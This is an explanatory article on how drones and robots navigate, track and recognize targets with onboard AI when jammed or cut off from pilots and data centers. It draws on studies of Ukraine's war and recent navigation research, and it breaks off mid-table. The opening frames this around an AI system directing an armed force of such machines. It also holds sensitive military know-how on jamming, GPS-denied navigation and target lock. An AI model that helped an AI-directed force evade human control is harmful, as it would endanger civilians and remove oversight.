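# Onboard AI autonomy in drones and robots that operate without data links

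## What does a drone or robot lose when its data links are cut?

Onboard autonomy is the ability of a drone or robot to steer, navigate or recognize objects using a computer it carries, without a pilot's commands or help from a distant data center. The software is often a small AI model, called an onboard model or edge model. Weapons with some of this ability are decades old. The war in Ukraine has made it a widespread concern because both armies rely heavily on drones and jam the radio signals that drones depend on. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

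The same ability would matter if an AI system, or a small group of people backed by one, directed an armed force of such machines. Whether the machines would stop if someone destroyed or disconnected the data centers depends on what "cut off" means. A drone can lose contact with its human operator, the satellite signals that give its position, or central compute, meaning the data centers that train large AI models and run them for many users or machines at once. Each of these losses can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one event.

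### One flight

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. Suppose one is sent to attack a truck ten kilometers away. CSIS counts three to six people behind such a strike: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Once the drone is in the air, they can control it only through a data link, which is any radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands, video or data between a machine and people or computers elsewhere.

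The link carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. If the video fails, the pilot cannot see where the drone is going. If the commands fail, the drone does whatever its maker has preset, such as hovering or landing, or it crashes. The pilot may still receive clear video from a drone that no longer responds. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned machines, including ground robots and uncrewed boats, become useless or drift off course when they lose the link. Near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, points out that people steered these machines from a distance. A ground robot that loses contact with its operator stops where it is, usually in the open.

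Onboard software can take over the end of the flight. With target lock, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen, and the software tracks it from one camera image to the next and steers the drone toward it, even if the signal is lost. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Russian and Ukrainian work on this to at least mid-2023. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Its earlier versions could also pursue a selected target after losing their link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

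Satellite navigation is separate from a drone's data links. GPS and similar systems work in one direction, with the receiver calculating its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. The simplest FPV drones can do without satellite navigation, since the pilot follows roads and tree lines in the video. A long-range drone flying to stored coordinates depends on it more. Without it, the drone must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the errors grow with distance. Fire Point, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has its drones compare camera images with a map to correct the last part of the route, its chief executive told the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Without GPS and constant communication*, September 2026). Losing both the pilot's link and satellite navigation is worse than losing one, because a drone without its pilot can still fly home by satellite, and a pilot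 can still bring home a drone that has lost its satellite signals.

The FPV drone doesn't use central compute in flight. Central compute is used beforehand to train the model behind target lock, and on the ground to run the software that alerts the crew to the truck. Ukraine's cloud-based Delta system collects reports from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a connected program analyzes battlefield video with AI and passes targets to strike units. Another helps drone crews plan missions and avoid friendly fire. If the servers for these systems went down during the flight, the pilot would still hit the truck, but the next crew might not know where to look, or might send a second drone after the same wreck.

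### How jamming works

A radio receiver picks up other transmissions on its frequency along with the intended signal, and its own electronics add random noise. It can recover the message only if the intended signal is strong enough relative to the rest. Engineers express this as the ratio S / (N + J), where S is the power of the intended signal at the receiver, N is the noise power and J is the power that arrives from a jammer. A jammer can block the message by raising J until the ratio is too low for the receiver to work, even if S stays the same. It doesn't need to break a code or take control of the drone.

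In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is ten kilometers from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometer from it, the jammer's signal is a hundred times stronger when it reaches the drone. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth weaken the pilot's signal further as the drone descends, so the link often fails in the last seconds before impact. Target lock works well in that case, but it is less useful when the link fails early, because a pilot who loses the picture before seeing the target cannot mark it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to hold the connection after launch.

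Satellite signals are far weaker. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, and their signals reach the ground at around a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, below the noise of the receiver itself. The receiver can detect the signal only by matching it against a pattern stored in advance. A jammer 20 kilometers away is a thousand times closer than the satellite. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, the jammer can match the satellite with about a millionth of the power, leaving antennas and terrain aside. An attacker can also send false satellite signals, a method called spoofing, which cause the drone to calculate a wrong position and navigate by it.

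Jamming does not interfere with the drone's onboard computing, or with signals sent through a cable. Since mid-2024 Russian forces have made wide use of FPV drones that unspool a thin optical fiber behind them to carry commands and video, and jamming has little effect on these. Such drones have little or no onboard autonomy, so a force can protect the link to the operator without any AI, although the fiber can be broken deliberately or by accident.

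### Training a model and running it

A drone can use AI with no connection to the computers that produced it because it needs only the trained model and a camera image to compute an answer. This kind of model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a formula for combining them with an image. In symbols, y = f(x, w), where x is the camera image, w the weights and y the answer, for example "truck, upper left". Training is the search for good values of w. A computer runs thousands of labeled images through the model, measures how far each answer is from the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, often going through the whole collection many times. Running the model, which engineers call inference, keeps w fixed and computes f once for each new image.

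Training takes much more effort than running. It needs the image collection, a lot of memory and a lot of computing, while running needs one calculation, done fast enough to keep up with the camera. Once training ends, w is a file. For a compact image-recognition model, it may hold a few million numbers and take up a few megabytes, about as much as a phone photo. Anyone who has the file can copy it onto ten thousand drones. Every copy gives the same answers as the original, and the calculation doesn't need a data center.

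Ukrainian companies' approach is to train small models on small datasets so that the models run on small, inexpensive chips, CSIS found in interviews for its 2025 study. The Institute for the Study of War similarly says that narrow tasks such as image recognition and target lock need little processing power and no data cloud. It judges, however, that Russia will need an elaborate cloud-based system to store frontline data and systematically train drones to tell targets apart. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the onboard AI compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly toward a match, without understanding the situation.

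The drone's copy of the model also stays fixed, so it does not learn from other drones' mistakes or adapt when the enemy changes its camouflage or builds better decoys. CSIS notes that target-recognition models need continual updates with real data from the field to stay accurate. Losing the radio link can therefore ruin a flight within seconds, while losing the computers that train the models has a gradual effect, as the models become outdated. A machine that relies on a model too large to run onboard still needs a working link to the computer that runs it, though that may be a local server in a vehicle or at a base rather than a data center.

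### In, on and out of the loop

Whether a machine is allowed to attack without a person is a separate matter from whether it can. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation of November 2026, gives the usual definitions of three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the system may find, recognize and track objects, but a person makes the final decision to attack. With a human on the loop, the system may choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone stepping in.

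The most influential official definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 edition used the same wording but said "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The change seems to matter little, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, equates the definition with "human out of the loop" and adds that international forums have not agreed on a definition. Equating the two is slightly imprecise, because the directive's category also includes weapons that an operator can override, which Just Security classes as "on the loop".

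Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, in the directive's terms, attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The FPV drone with target lock therefore remains semi-autonomous after it loses its link, because the pilot chose the truck. A drone ordered to search an area and hit any tank it recognizes would be autonomous, because the drone picks which tank to attack. Some cases are harder to classify. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The article raises the question of whether the drones may then hunt the tanks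 one by one, which the directive does not settle.

When the link is cut, a weapon that needs human approval cannot get it, and a supervised weapon must either stop or continue with the human out of the loop. The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. That requirement is missing from the 2023 text, at least in the unofficial copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The 2023 text keeps a general requirement that weapons complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. Without a link, a weapon that cannot stay within those limits can only break off the attack.

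The rule may change again. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks a hasty revision could pose to American and allied forces. The Pentagon does not seem to have reissued the directive by early December.

Such rules can limit a machine that is technically able to do more. Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself, but its operator has to make the final decision on an attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software already allow every step from search to attack without an operator. An expert who spoke to UNN thought this premature because a system error on a 200-kilometer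 flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians. The two views are compatible, since a machine may be able to attempt a mission that a careful commander would not trust it with. A force that cared little about civilians would be less constrained by such concerns.

### Weapons that have long finished the job alone

Heat-seeking missiles entered service in the 1950s. The seeker finds a hot spot in its field of view, the missile steers toward it, and the pilot can turn away after firing. CNAS (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, recounts how the US military went on to develop and field munitions that could complete an attack on their own once a person had fired them. In the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles matched camera images against stored pictures of the terrain. The directive counts "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use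 them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

The Israeli Harpy goes a step further. It loiters over an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one it finds, without an operator choosing the target. Its manufacturer's brochure, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and claims more than 40 years of operational experience. Just Security dates the capability to the early 1990s and says it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Either date is well before today's AI boom. The Harpy was possible so early because a working radar is easy to recognize by its transmissions. A parked truck gives off no such signal, and a camera has to distinguish it from many harmless objects of the same shape. Small trained models are an attempt to solve that harder problem on aircraft cheap enough to lose by the thousand.

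Single attacks have long been possible without a data link or a data center, but an armed force also depends on software that combines reports, assigns tasks and tracks where each drone is and whose it is. CSIS expects this software eventually to make decisions across the whole sequence from detection to strike. The force also needs people and computers to retrain the models, and depots to recharge, repair and replace the machines. If central compute were destroyed or disconnected, which functions of an AI-directed force would stop, which would continue, and for how long?

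## How does a drone find its way without satellite signals or a pilot?

A drone can keep navigating after it loses every outside connection, because it can carry all the sensors and data it needs. The autopilot steers by comparing the drone's position with the next point on a stored route, which the operator sets before launch. The position is harder to determine without satellite navigation or the pilot's view. The drone can estimate it by adding up its movements from a known starting point, and it can correct the estimate by recognizing the ground below.

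### Dead reckoning

Dead reckoning means working out a position from a starting point and the movement since then. Ships' navigators did this with a compass, a clock and the ship's speed, and a drone does it with accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The computer adds up the accelerations to get a speed, then adds up the speeds to get a distance. The method needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it.

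Accelerometer errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the calculated speed is wrong by bt after a time t, and the calculated position is wrong by ½bt². An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the calculated position off by 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten.

Gyroscope errors make this worse. The computer uses gyroscopes to work out which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. If "down" is wrong by 0.06 degrees, about a thousandth of gravity stays in the horizontal reading, with the same effect as the accelerometer error above. If a gyroscope drifts at a constant rate w, the error in "down" grows during the flight, and the position error after time t is gwt³/6, where g is gravity. A drift of one degree per hour gives an error of about 1.7 kilometers after ten minutes. Airliners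 and submarines carry far better sensors, but these cost too much for a drone meant for a single flight.

### Visual odometry

A camera can measure movement more directly. In visual odometry, the software picks out small distinctive patches in an image, such as the corner of a roof. It then finds them in the next image and measures how far they have shifted. If the camera points straight down, the distance flown is d = hs/f, where h is the height above the ground, s is the shift in pixels and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a height of 100 meters and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels means the drone has moved 2 meters.

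At 200 meters the same shift would mean 4 meters of travel, and a single camera cannot distinguish the two cases from its images alone. A 5 percent error in the height produces a 5 percent error in the distance. Many systems therefore combine the camera with accelerometers and gyroscopes. These sensors supply the scale and cover moments when the image is blurred, while the camera slows the growth of their errors.

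The remaining error grows mainly with distance, since each comparison adds a small error that is not corrected later. If the error is 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone is 1 kilometer off after 100 kilometers. A heading error of one degree would put it 1.7 kilometers to the side over the same distance. A robot that moves around a building can cancel some of this drift when it returns to a place it has already seen, but a drone on a one-way flight can't because it doesn't pass the same place twice.

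Drift varies a lot between flights, even with the same drone. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone with which a Czech university team won a German competition for flight without satellite navigation. On six competition flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 kilometers, odometry alone had a root-mean-square error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 8 to 53 meters. Drift rose sharply when a mount that shielded the camera and motion sensors from motor vibration failed. Only three of the nine teams in the competition flew autonomously for more than 100 meters. The teams' biggest difficulty was getting reliable odometry.

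### Map matching

Map matching removes the accumulated error in the drone's estimated position by comparing camera images with stored images or maps whose coordinates are known. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides this work into a coarse search and a fine match, and reports tests on recorded flights over the Chinese cities of Changsha and Qingdao.

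Before the flight, the software cuts a satellite image into equal tiles, and a neural network turns each tile into a list of numbers called a descriptor. The network is trained to give similar descriptors to pictures of the same place, even when the light or season differs. During the flight, the network computes a descriptor for the current camera image, and the software looks for the most similar stored descriptor. It measures similarity as (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two descriptors treated as vectors. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction. This coarse search only narrows the drone's position to a tile, and the drone could still be anywhere within it.

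For the fine match, the software looks for points that appear in both the camera image and the satellite image, such as the same road junction. Some of these pairs will be wrong, so the software takes many small random samples of pairs and works out, for each sample, how to shift, turn and stretch one image to lay it over the other. It keeps the solution that fits the most pairs. That solution links the center of the camera image to a point on the satellite image. If the camera points straight down, the coordinates of that point are the drone's position.

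On the Changsha flights, the coarse search alone came within 25 meters of the true position in 54 percent of cases, and the full process did so in 93 percent. When an older matching method without a neural network followed the same coarse search, the figure was 56 percent, so the trained networks account for most of the improvement. The mean error was about 18 meters, excluding stretches where the estimate was more than 50 meters off. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on a workstation.

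Laying one flat picture over another works less well where the ground has hills or tall buildings. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) gives each matched point a height from public elevation data and then calculates which camera position would produce the image. The elevation data covers only bare ground, so a correct match on a 30-meter roof gets a height 30 meters too low. All the roofs in a neighborhood can distort the calculated position in the same direction, so choosing the position that fits the most matches doesn't expose the error. Discarding matches on buildings marked in OpenStreetMap, a free public map, raised the share of images located to within 50 meters from 88 to 96 percent.

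A position fix takes more computing than an odometry step, and some attempts fail, so a drone needs both. On the drone that Sharma (2026), in *NGPS*, describes, map fixes arrived once or twice a second and odometry updates 10 to 20 times a second. A filter combines the two according to how large an error it expects from each. In one dimension, the combined position is

x = x₁ + K(x₂ − x₁), with K = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

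where x₁ is the position from odometry, x₂ the map fix, and σ₁ and σ₂ their expected errors. Suppose odometry has an expected error of 30 meters and the fix one of 5 meters. Then K is 900/925, or about 0.97, and the estimate moves 97 percent of the way to the fix. Drift starts again from there, so the error depends on how far the drone has flown since its last good fix, however long the whole flight is.

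A false position fix can do more damage than a missing one. Sharma's filter gives poor matches less weight, which reduced the error by 11 percent compared with treating all matches alike. Deng and Sentis discard any fix that disagrees too strongly with the motion estimate. If the drone has drifted further than the filter expects, that check can discard a correct fix.

### Accuracy in recent tests

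| Study | Test area | Height above ground | Speed | Position error | Where the software ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | City, suburbs and farmland | 60–150 m | 2–4 m/s | 2.9 m | On the drone |
| Werner and colleagues | Erding airbase, Germany | Below 25 m | 1.2–1.7 m/s | 6–11 m | On the drone |
| Deng and Sentis | Eight sites in Austin, Texas | Varied | About 7 m/s | 5.9 m | On the ground, after the flights |

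Sharma's test is the best evidence that matching with satellite images can run on a small drone in real time. The reference positions came from a satellite receiver accurate to about 2 centimeters, and odometry alone had an error of 10.4 meters on the same flights. But the test was the work of one independent researcher and covered five flights of 6 to 12 minutes at walking to jogging speed. A propeller-driven long-range attack drone flies at roughly 50 meters per second, and none of the three studies tested speeds close to that.

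The Czech team flew too low for satellite photos to be much use, because trees and buildings look very different from the side than from above. Other teams tried such photos and found them highly unreliable. The team's winning drone used lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to map the heights of nearby objects, and compared the edges of tall ones with a height map made from public survey data. In a test before the competition, the team deliberately gave the software a starting point 32 meters from the true one. After the drone passed some trees, the error fell to about 4 meters.

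The competition results are less precise than they appear in the table, because satellite navigation was forbidden and the team had to reconstruct the true flight paths by hand from landmarks it could locate to within 5 meters. On two of the six flights, odometry alone was slightly more accurate than the corrected estimate, which suggests that map matching helps little when drift is already small. The drone never completed the 9-kilometer course. Its longest flight was 1.4 kilometers, and low batteries and technical faults ended most flights.

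Deng and Sentis covered by far the greatest distance, 55 kilometers, but they processed the video afterward. They also had no recorded motion-sensor data, so they simulated odometry by adding random errors to the path recorded by satellite navigation. Their most accurate image matcher needed more memory than the small onboard computer they tried it on had. A lighter one took 130 milliseconds per image on that computer and found a usable match in 92.5 percent of images, compared with 99.2 percent for the larger one. The 5.9-meter result comes from the larger matcher, so a small drone might not achieve it.

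### From cruise missiles to hobby computers

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN trace the method to the Tomahawk missile's Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator. Tomahawks also used a radar altimeter to compare the ground's rise and fall with stored height profiles, a precursor of the Czech team's method. The weak computers of the time could do this because planners fixed the route in advance and the missile had to check its position only over a few prepared stretches.

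Russia's X-101 cruise missile also uses scene matching, with an optical unit called Otblesk-U. According to an investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, the unit weighs about 20 kilograms, and a 1980s-type processor running at about 25 megahertz handles its data. Molfar and AIN compare this system with a newer Russian module, Susanin, which does visual navigation with AI on a credit-card-sized computer similar to those hobbyists buy. That computer's clock speed is at least 60 times higher.

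According to the investigation, Russia uses Susanin on the long-range Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones and on the smaller Molniya, and could move it to other weapons. These details come from a single investigation, but they are plausible because the published experiments show that a small computer can do scene matching, and a light module makes it possible on drones that could not carry a 20-kilogram unit.

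### When the ground doesn't match the map

A drone that goes too long without a position fix may be unable to get another. To save computing, the software usually searches only the map tiles near the drone's estimated position, so it can't find the right tile once the drone has drifted outside that area. Searching more widely brings in more places that look alike. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a method that tackles this by comparing the arrangement and shapes of buildings with a database of building outlines, ignoring what the surfaces look like.

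In tests on seven flights around Denver, at heights of 97 to 116 meters, the method located the drone every time within a search area of 254 square kilometers, while two earlier methods run for comparison never did. In an area of 452 square kilometers, it succeeded on five of the seven flights. The remaining error was between 4 and 41 meters, and each search took up to 1.5 seconds on a consumer graphics processor that the drone did not carry. The method could help a drone that is lost over a city, but not over a forest.

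Night is a problem for any method that uses an ordinary camera. A thermal camera works in the dark, but it records heat, while the stored picture usually shows the ground in daylight. Terlizzi and Fathian flew around midday and acknowledge that they tested mostly in clear daytime conditions. On one flight, several days after a snowfall, the software mistook patches of snow for buildings, and the correct location, which had briefly ranked first among the candidates, dropped down the list before returning to first place later in the flight.

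Map matching and odometry both need distinctive points, so they can fail at the same time over farmland, where one part of a field looks much like the next. In Sharma's tests, map matching worked on 84 percent of attempts over farmland, compared with 92 percent over city rooftops. Odometry also had its largest error, 15 meters, over farmland. The combined error on that flight was only 2.7 meters, but the flight lasted six minutes. A drone that crosses open country for an hour might go much longer between good fixes.

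The ground also changes after someone photographs it. *Visual Place Recognition for Large-Scale UAV Applications* (Papapetros, Kansizoglou and Gasteratos, 2025) presents about a million aerial images of 170,000 places in Estonia, taken between 2011 and 2021. Earlier aerial collections had too few pictures of the same place at different times to train networks to handle seasonal changes or new construction. Artillery can alter a town faster than the seasons or builders do. Failing to find matches is fairly safe, since the drone falls back on odometry. Deng and Sentis warn that a large structure missing from the map is more dangerous, because it can produce many matches that agree on the same wrong position.

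Places are also hard to recognize from above because they can appear at any angle. A compass helps, but at Erding its readings were wrong by up to 30 degrees in some areas. Papapetros and colleagues used networks designed to recognize a place however the image is turned, which found the right place about 12 percent more often, on average, than the best ordinary network.

A drone's height determines how much ground its camera sees. A camera with a 90-degree field of view sees a strip 200 meters wide from a height of 100 meters, and one 1.2 kilometers wide from 600 meters, so a tile that suits one height matches poorly at the other. In *HE-VPR*, He, Shao and colleagues (2026) prepare a separate set of tiles for each range of heights. Their software first estimates the height range from the camera image and then searches only the set for that range, which uses up to 90 percent less memory than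 searching all the tiles.

Even with suitable tiles, images taken from higher up show less detail. On Sharma's flight at 150 meters, matching failed on 22 percent of attempts and the error rose to 6 meters, compared with 2 to 3 meters on the lower flights. Below about 40 meters, the view differs too much from a satellite image for the method to work well.

### Maps prepared before launch

All of these systems need a map loaded before takeoff. Storage is not much of an obstacle. The satellite images in Sharma's tests show about 0.3 meters of ground per pixel, so a square kilometer takes 11 million pixels, or about 33 megabytes uncompressed. A corridor 100 kilometers long and 10 kilometers wide would take 33 gigabytes, which ordinary photo compression would reduce to a few gigabytes, small enough for a memory card. No one has to fly over the area first if public data covers it. Deng and Sentis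 built their maps entirely from public sources, and the Czech team prepared for a competition that banned reconnaissance flights.

Within the mapped area, the drone can still estimate its position if it is jammed or loses central compute, although the map slowly goes out of date if nobody replaces it. Outside that area, the drone has only odometry and dead reckoning, and its error starts growing again. A commander has to load another map before sending it somewhere new.

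A mission may also require the drone to find something once it reaches the right place. The competition organizers marked the waypoints with red flags and gave their positions on a printed map, accurate to within about 20 meters. The Czech drone flew to each expected position and used a camera and a small image-recognition model to look for the flag. If it didn't detect one, it flew a square search pattern. Over the six competition flights, it found 11 of the 13 flags it looked for. The flags were stationary, whereas a target such as a truck could move.

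## How does a small onboard model recognize a target and stay on it?

A drone that has reached the right area still has to find its target in the camera image and keep it in view while both are moving. Two kinds of software do this. A tracker follows an object that a person has marked on the screen, and it doesn't need to identify what the object is. A detector searches the image for the types of object it was trained on, so nobody has to mark them. Target lock needs only a tracker, while automatic target recognition, which CSIS describes as detecting, classifying and then tracking objects, also needs a detector.

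### Following a marked object

The tracker starts with a box that the pilot places around a truck. It stores the part of the image inside the box, called a template, either as pixels or as numbers that a neural network computes from them. In each new image, the software compares the template with many positions near the truck's last position. It then outputs a new box at the best match, usually with a score for how good the match is.

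Searching only near the target's last position saves computing and makes the tracker less likely to jump to a similar truck elsewhere in the picture. At 30 images per second, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves about half a meter between images, so its own motion rarely takes it out of the search area. A sudden camera movement can shift the whole picture much further. If the target ends up outside the search area, the tracker loses it no matter how good the matching is, according to *FocusTrack* (2025), a paper on following small drones in thermal video. Searching the whole image avoids this but takes far more computing.

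The template has to change during the flight, because the truck looks bigger as the drone approaches and different when it turns. If the software updates the template while a tree covers half the truck, the tree becomes part of the template, and the tracker may follow the tree. The system in *SDG-Track* (2025) reduces this risk by updating the template only after the object's size and shape have stayed stable for 50 images in a row.

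When the truck disappears behind a building, the tracker has nothing to match. The software can bridge a short gap by predicting the truck's position from its earlier movement, using a filter similar to the one that combines odometry and map fixes. The prediction soon becomes useless if the truck brakes or turns. Trackers can also fail to find an object that returns after a long absence or in an unexpected place. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that its own tracker has this problem and occasionally settles on a look-alike. If two identical trucks drive under a bridge, the drone could follow the wrong one out, and without a video link the pilot would not know.

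When an obstacle hides the target, a drone can fly around the obstacle to look behind it. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) describes tests of this on a small commercial drone. With one earlier method, the drone stopped when the target stayed hidden for long, and with another it failed to get around the obstacles. With the new method, it found the target again and was not misled by other objects of the same type. However, a computer on the ground processed the drone's video and sent back commands, so this drone could not do the same without its data link.

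Basic tracking needs much less computing. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Guided UAV Tracking* that their tracker processed 258.7 images per second on a standard collection of drone videos, with a precision of 82.8 percent. Precision in such tests usually means the share of images in which the center of the tracker's box is within 20 pixels of the object's true center. By that measure, the tracker was off by more than 20 pixels in about one image in six.

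### From the image to the controls

If the box around the target is left of the image center, the drone needs to turn left, and the same applies to up and down. The autopilot converts the correction into changes in motor speed or control surface position. The next image shows how much error remains, and the process repeats. The SDG-Track system similarly uses its output to turn a camera and keep an object in view. This kind of steering needs no map or coordinates, so it still works when satellite navigation is jammed.

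An onboard model reacts faster than a pilot can over a poor link. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the problems FPV pilots face, and in that time a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 meters. Onboard software can work with an image that is a small fraction of a second old.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a system in which one algorithm tracks the target and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. On the company's current drone, the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 meters, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At 100 km/h this takes 18 seconds, which gives the tracker little time to drift or lose the target behind an obstacle. The company's founder told NPR that this AI is very different from the AI in data centers or even self-driving cars.

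### Finding objects of trained types

A detector takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes with scores below a chosen threshold. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular series of detectors that began in 2016, is fast because one neural network predicts all the boxes and classes from the full image.

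A basic detector treats every image separately, so it can find a truck again after any length of absence but can't tell whether it is the same truck. Adding a tracker makes up for this. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reports that software on one version of the Ukrainian Kolibri drone draws rectangles around the objects it detects, and the drone steers itself to the target after the operator confirms the attack. Recognition can also correct the mark a pilot places on a target. In Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*, a Ukrainian pilot says that if he places the mark away from a car, his guidance system adjusts to the car because its training included cars and motorcycles.

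To label training images for a detector, people draw a box around each object and mark it with a class. Developers often start with a model trained on everyday photographs and train it further on their own smaller collection. The most common starting collection, MS COCO, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labeled objects in 91 classes, including apples and suitcases. Images of military equipment are much scarcer, but the war in Ukraine has produced many of them. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said that the system on Ukraine's Hornet drone was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

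The detector learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training images, not what a tank is. These patterns may include the turret, but also the mud around the tank if most of the training tanks stood in mud. Such shortcuts work only on images that resemble the training images. A tank seen from the side has a row of wheels and a long gun, whereas from directly above it is closer to a rectangle with a circle on it. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) presents a collection of drone images taken from different heights and angles, by day and at night, because existing collections lacked that variety. Weather also changes an object's appearance. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) found that in images taken from high above in dense fog, a detector can mistake parts of the background for objects.

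A detector can label only the types of object it was trained to recognize. One trained on minivans but not ambulances may overlook an ambulance or label it a minivan. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system whose classes include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. A label such as "truck" doesn't show which side the truck belongs to or who is in it.

### How far away a detector works

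According to CSIS, recognition ranges have grown from an initial 300 meters to an average of about 1 kilometer in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high numbers. The ranges are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector was right at those distances.

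Recognition depends heavily on how many pixels the target covers. At a distance of one kilometer, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,000 pixels wide shows a strip two kilometers across, so a six-meter truck is only three pixels long. No detector can reliably tell a truck from a shed with so little detail. A lens that shows a tenth of that width gives the truck 30 pixels, but the drone then sees only 200 meters of ground and could easily miss the truck.

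Range therefore varies with the size of the target. In November 2024, the company behind ZIR claimed that its system recognized targets at 150 to 800 meters, depending on their type (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system*, 2024). CSIS's study, published four months later, says that ZIR detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometer away. The system may have improved in between, or the later figure may apply only to large vehicles.

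### Tests on unfamiliar images

Independent tests, mostly on images unlike those the detectors were trained on, have produced much weaker results than manufacturers claim. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors, trained only on civilian images, had to find people and vehicles. The score was average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. A detection counted as correct if its box and the true box overlapped by at least half of the total area they covered.

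On the drone footage, the best detector scored 27.1 percent after extra training on civilian drone images and 17.5 percent without it. For small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 percent on a stricter measure that requires closer-fitting boxes. Some of the errors were harmless, with boxes counted as wrong only because they left out a tank's gun barrel. A company with plenty of battlefield footage should do better than these models. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial. They also found that larger models generally outperformed smaller ones, which is a disadvantage for drones that can carry only a small computer.

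Camouflage can make a detector less accurate even on the types of vehicle it was trained to recognize. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle, using 24 uncamouflaged images of each. Its score on a strict form of average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups with the vehicle still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. CSIS says in its study that AI can pick out camouflaged equipment that people overlook. That may be true of a model trained on many camouflaged examples, but Stein and colleagues' result suggests that a detector doesn't learn to do this from images of uncamouflaged vehicles.

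*AegisBench* (2026) is the broadest test of weather and light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two high school students, trained three detectors to find people in aerial search-and-rescue images, then altered the test images to imitate difficult conditions. They published their code and all their results. The table shows the share of people that one detector, a recent YOLO model, found with each effect at its strongest.

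| Condition | High-altitude photographs | Lower-altitude video |
|---|---|---|
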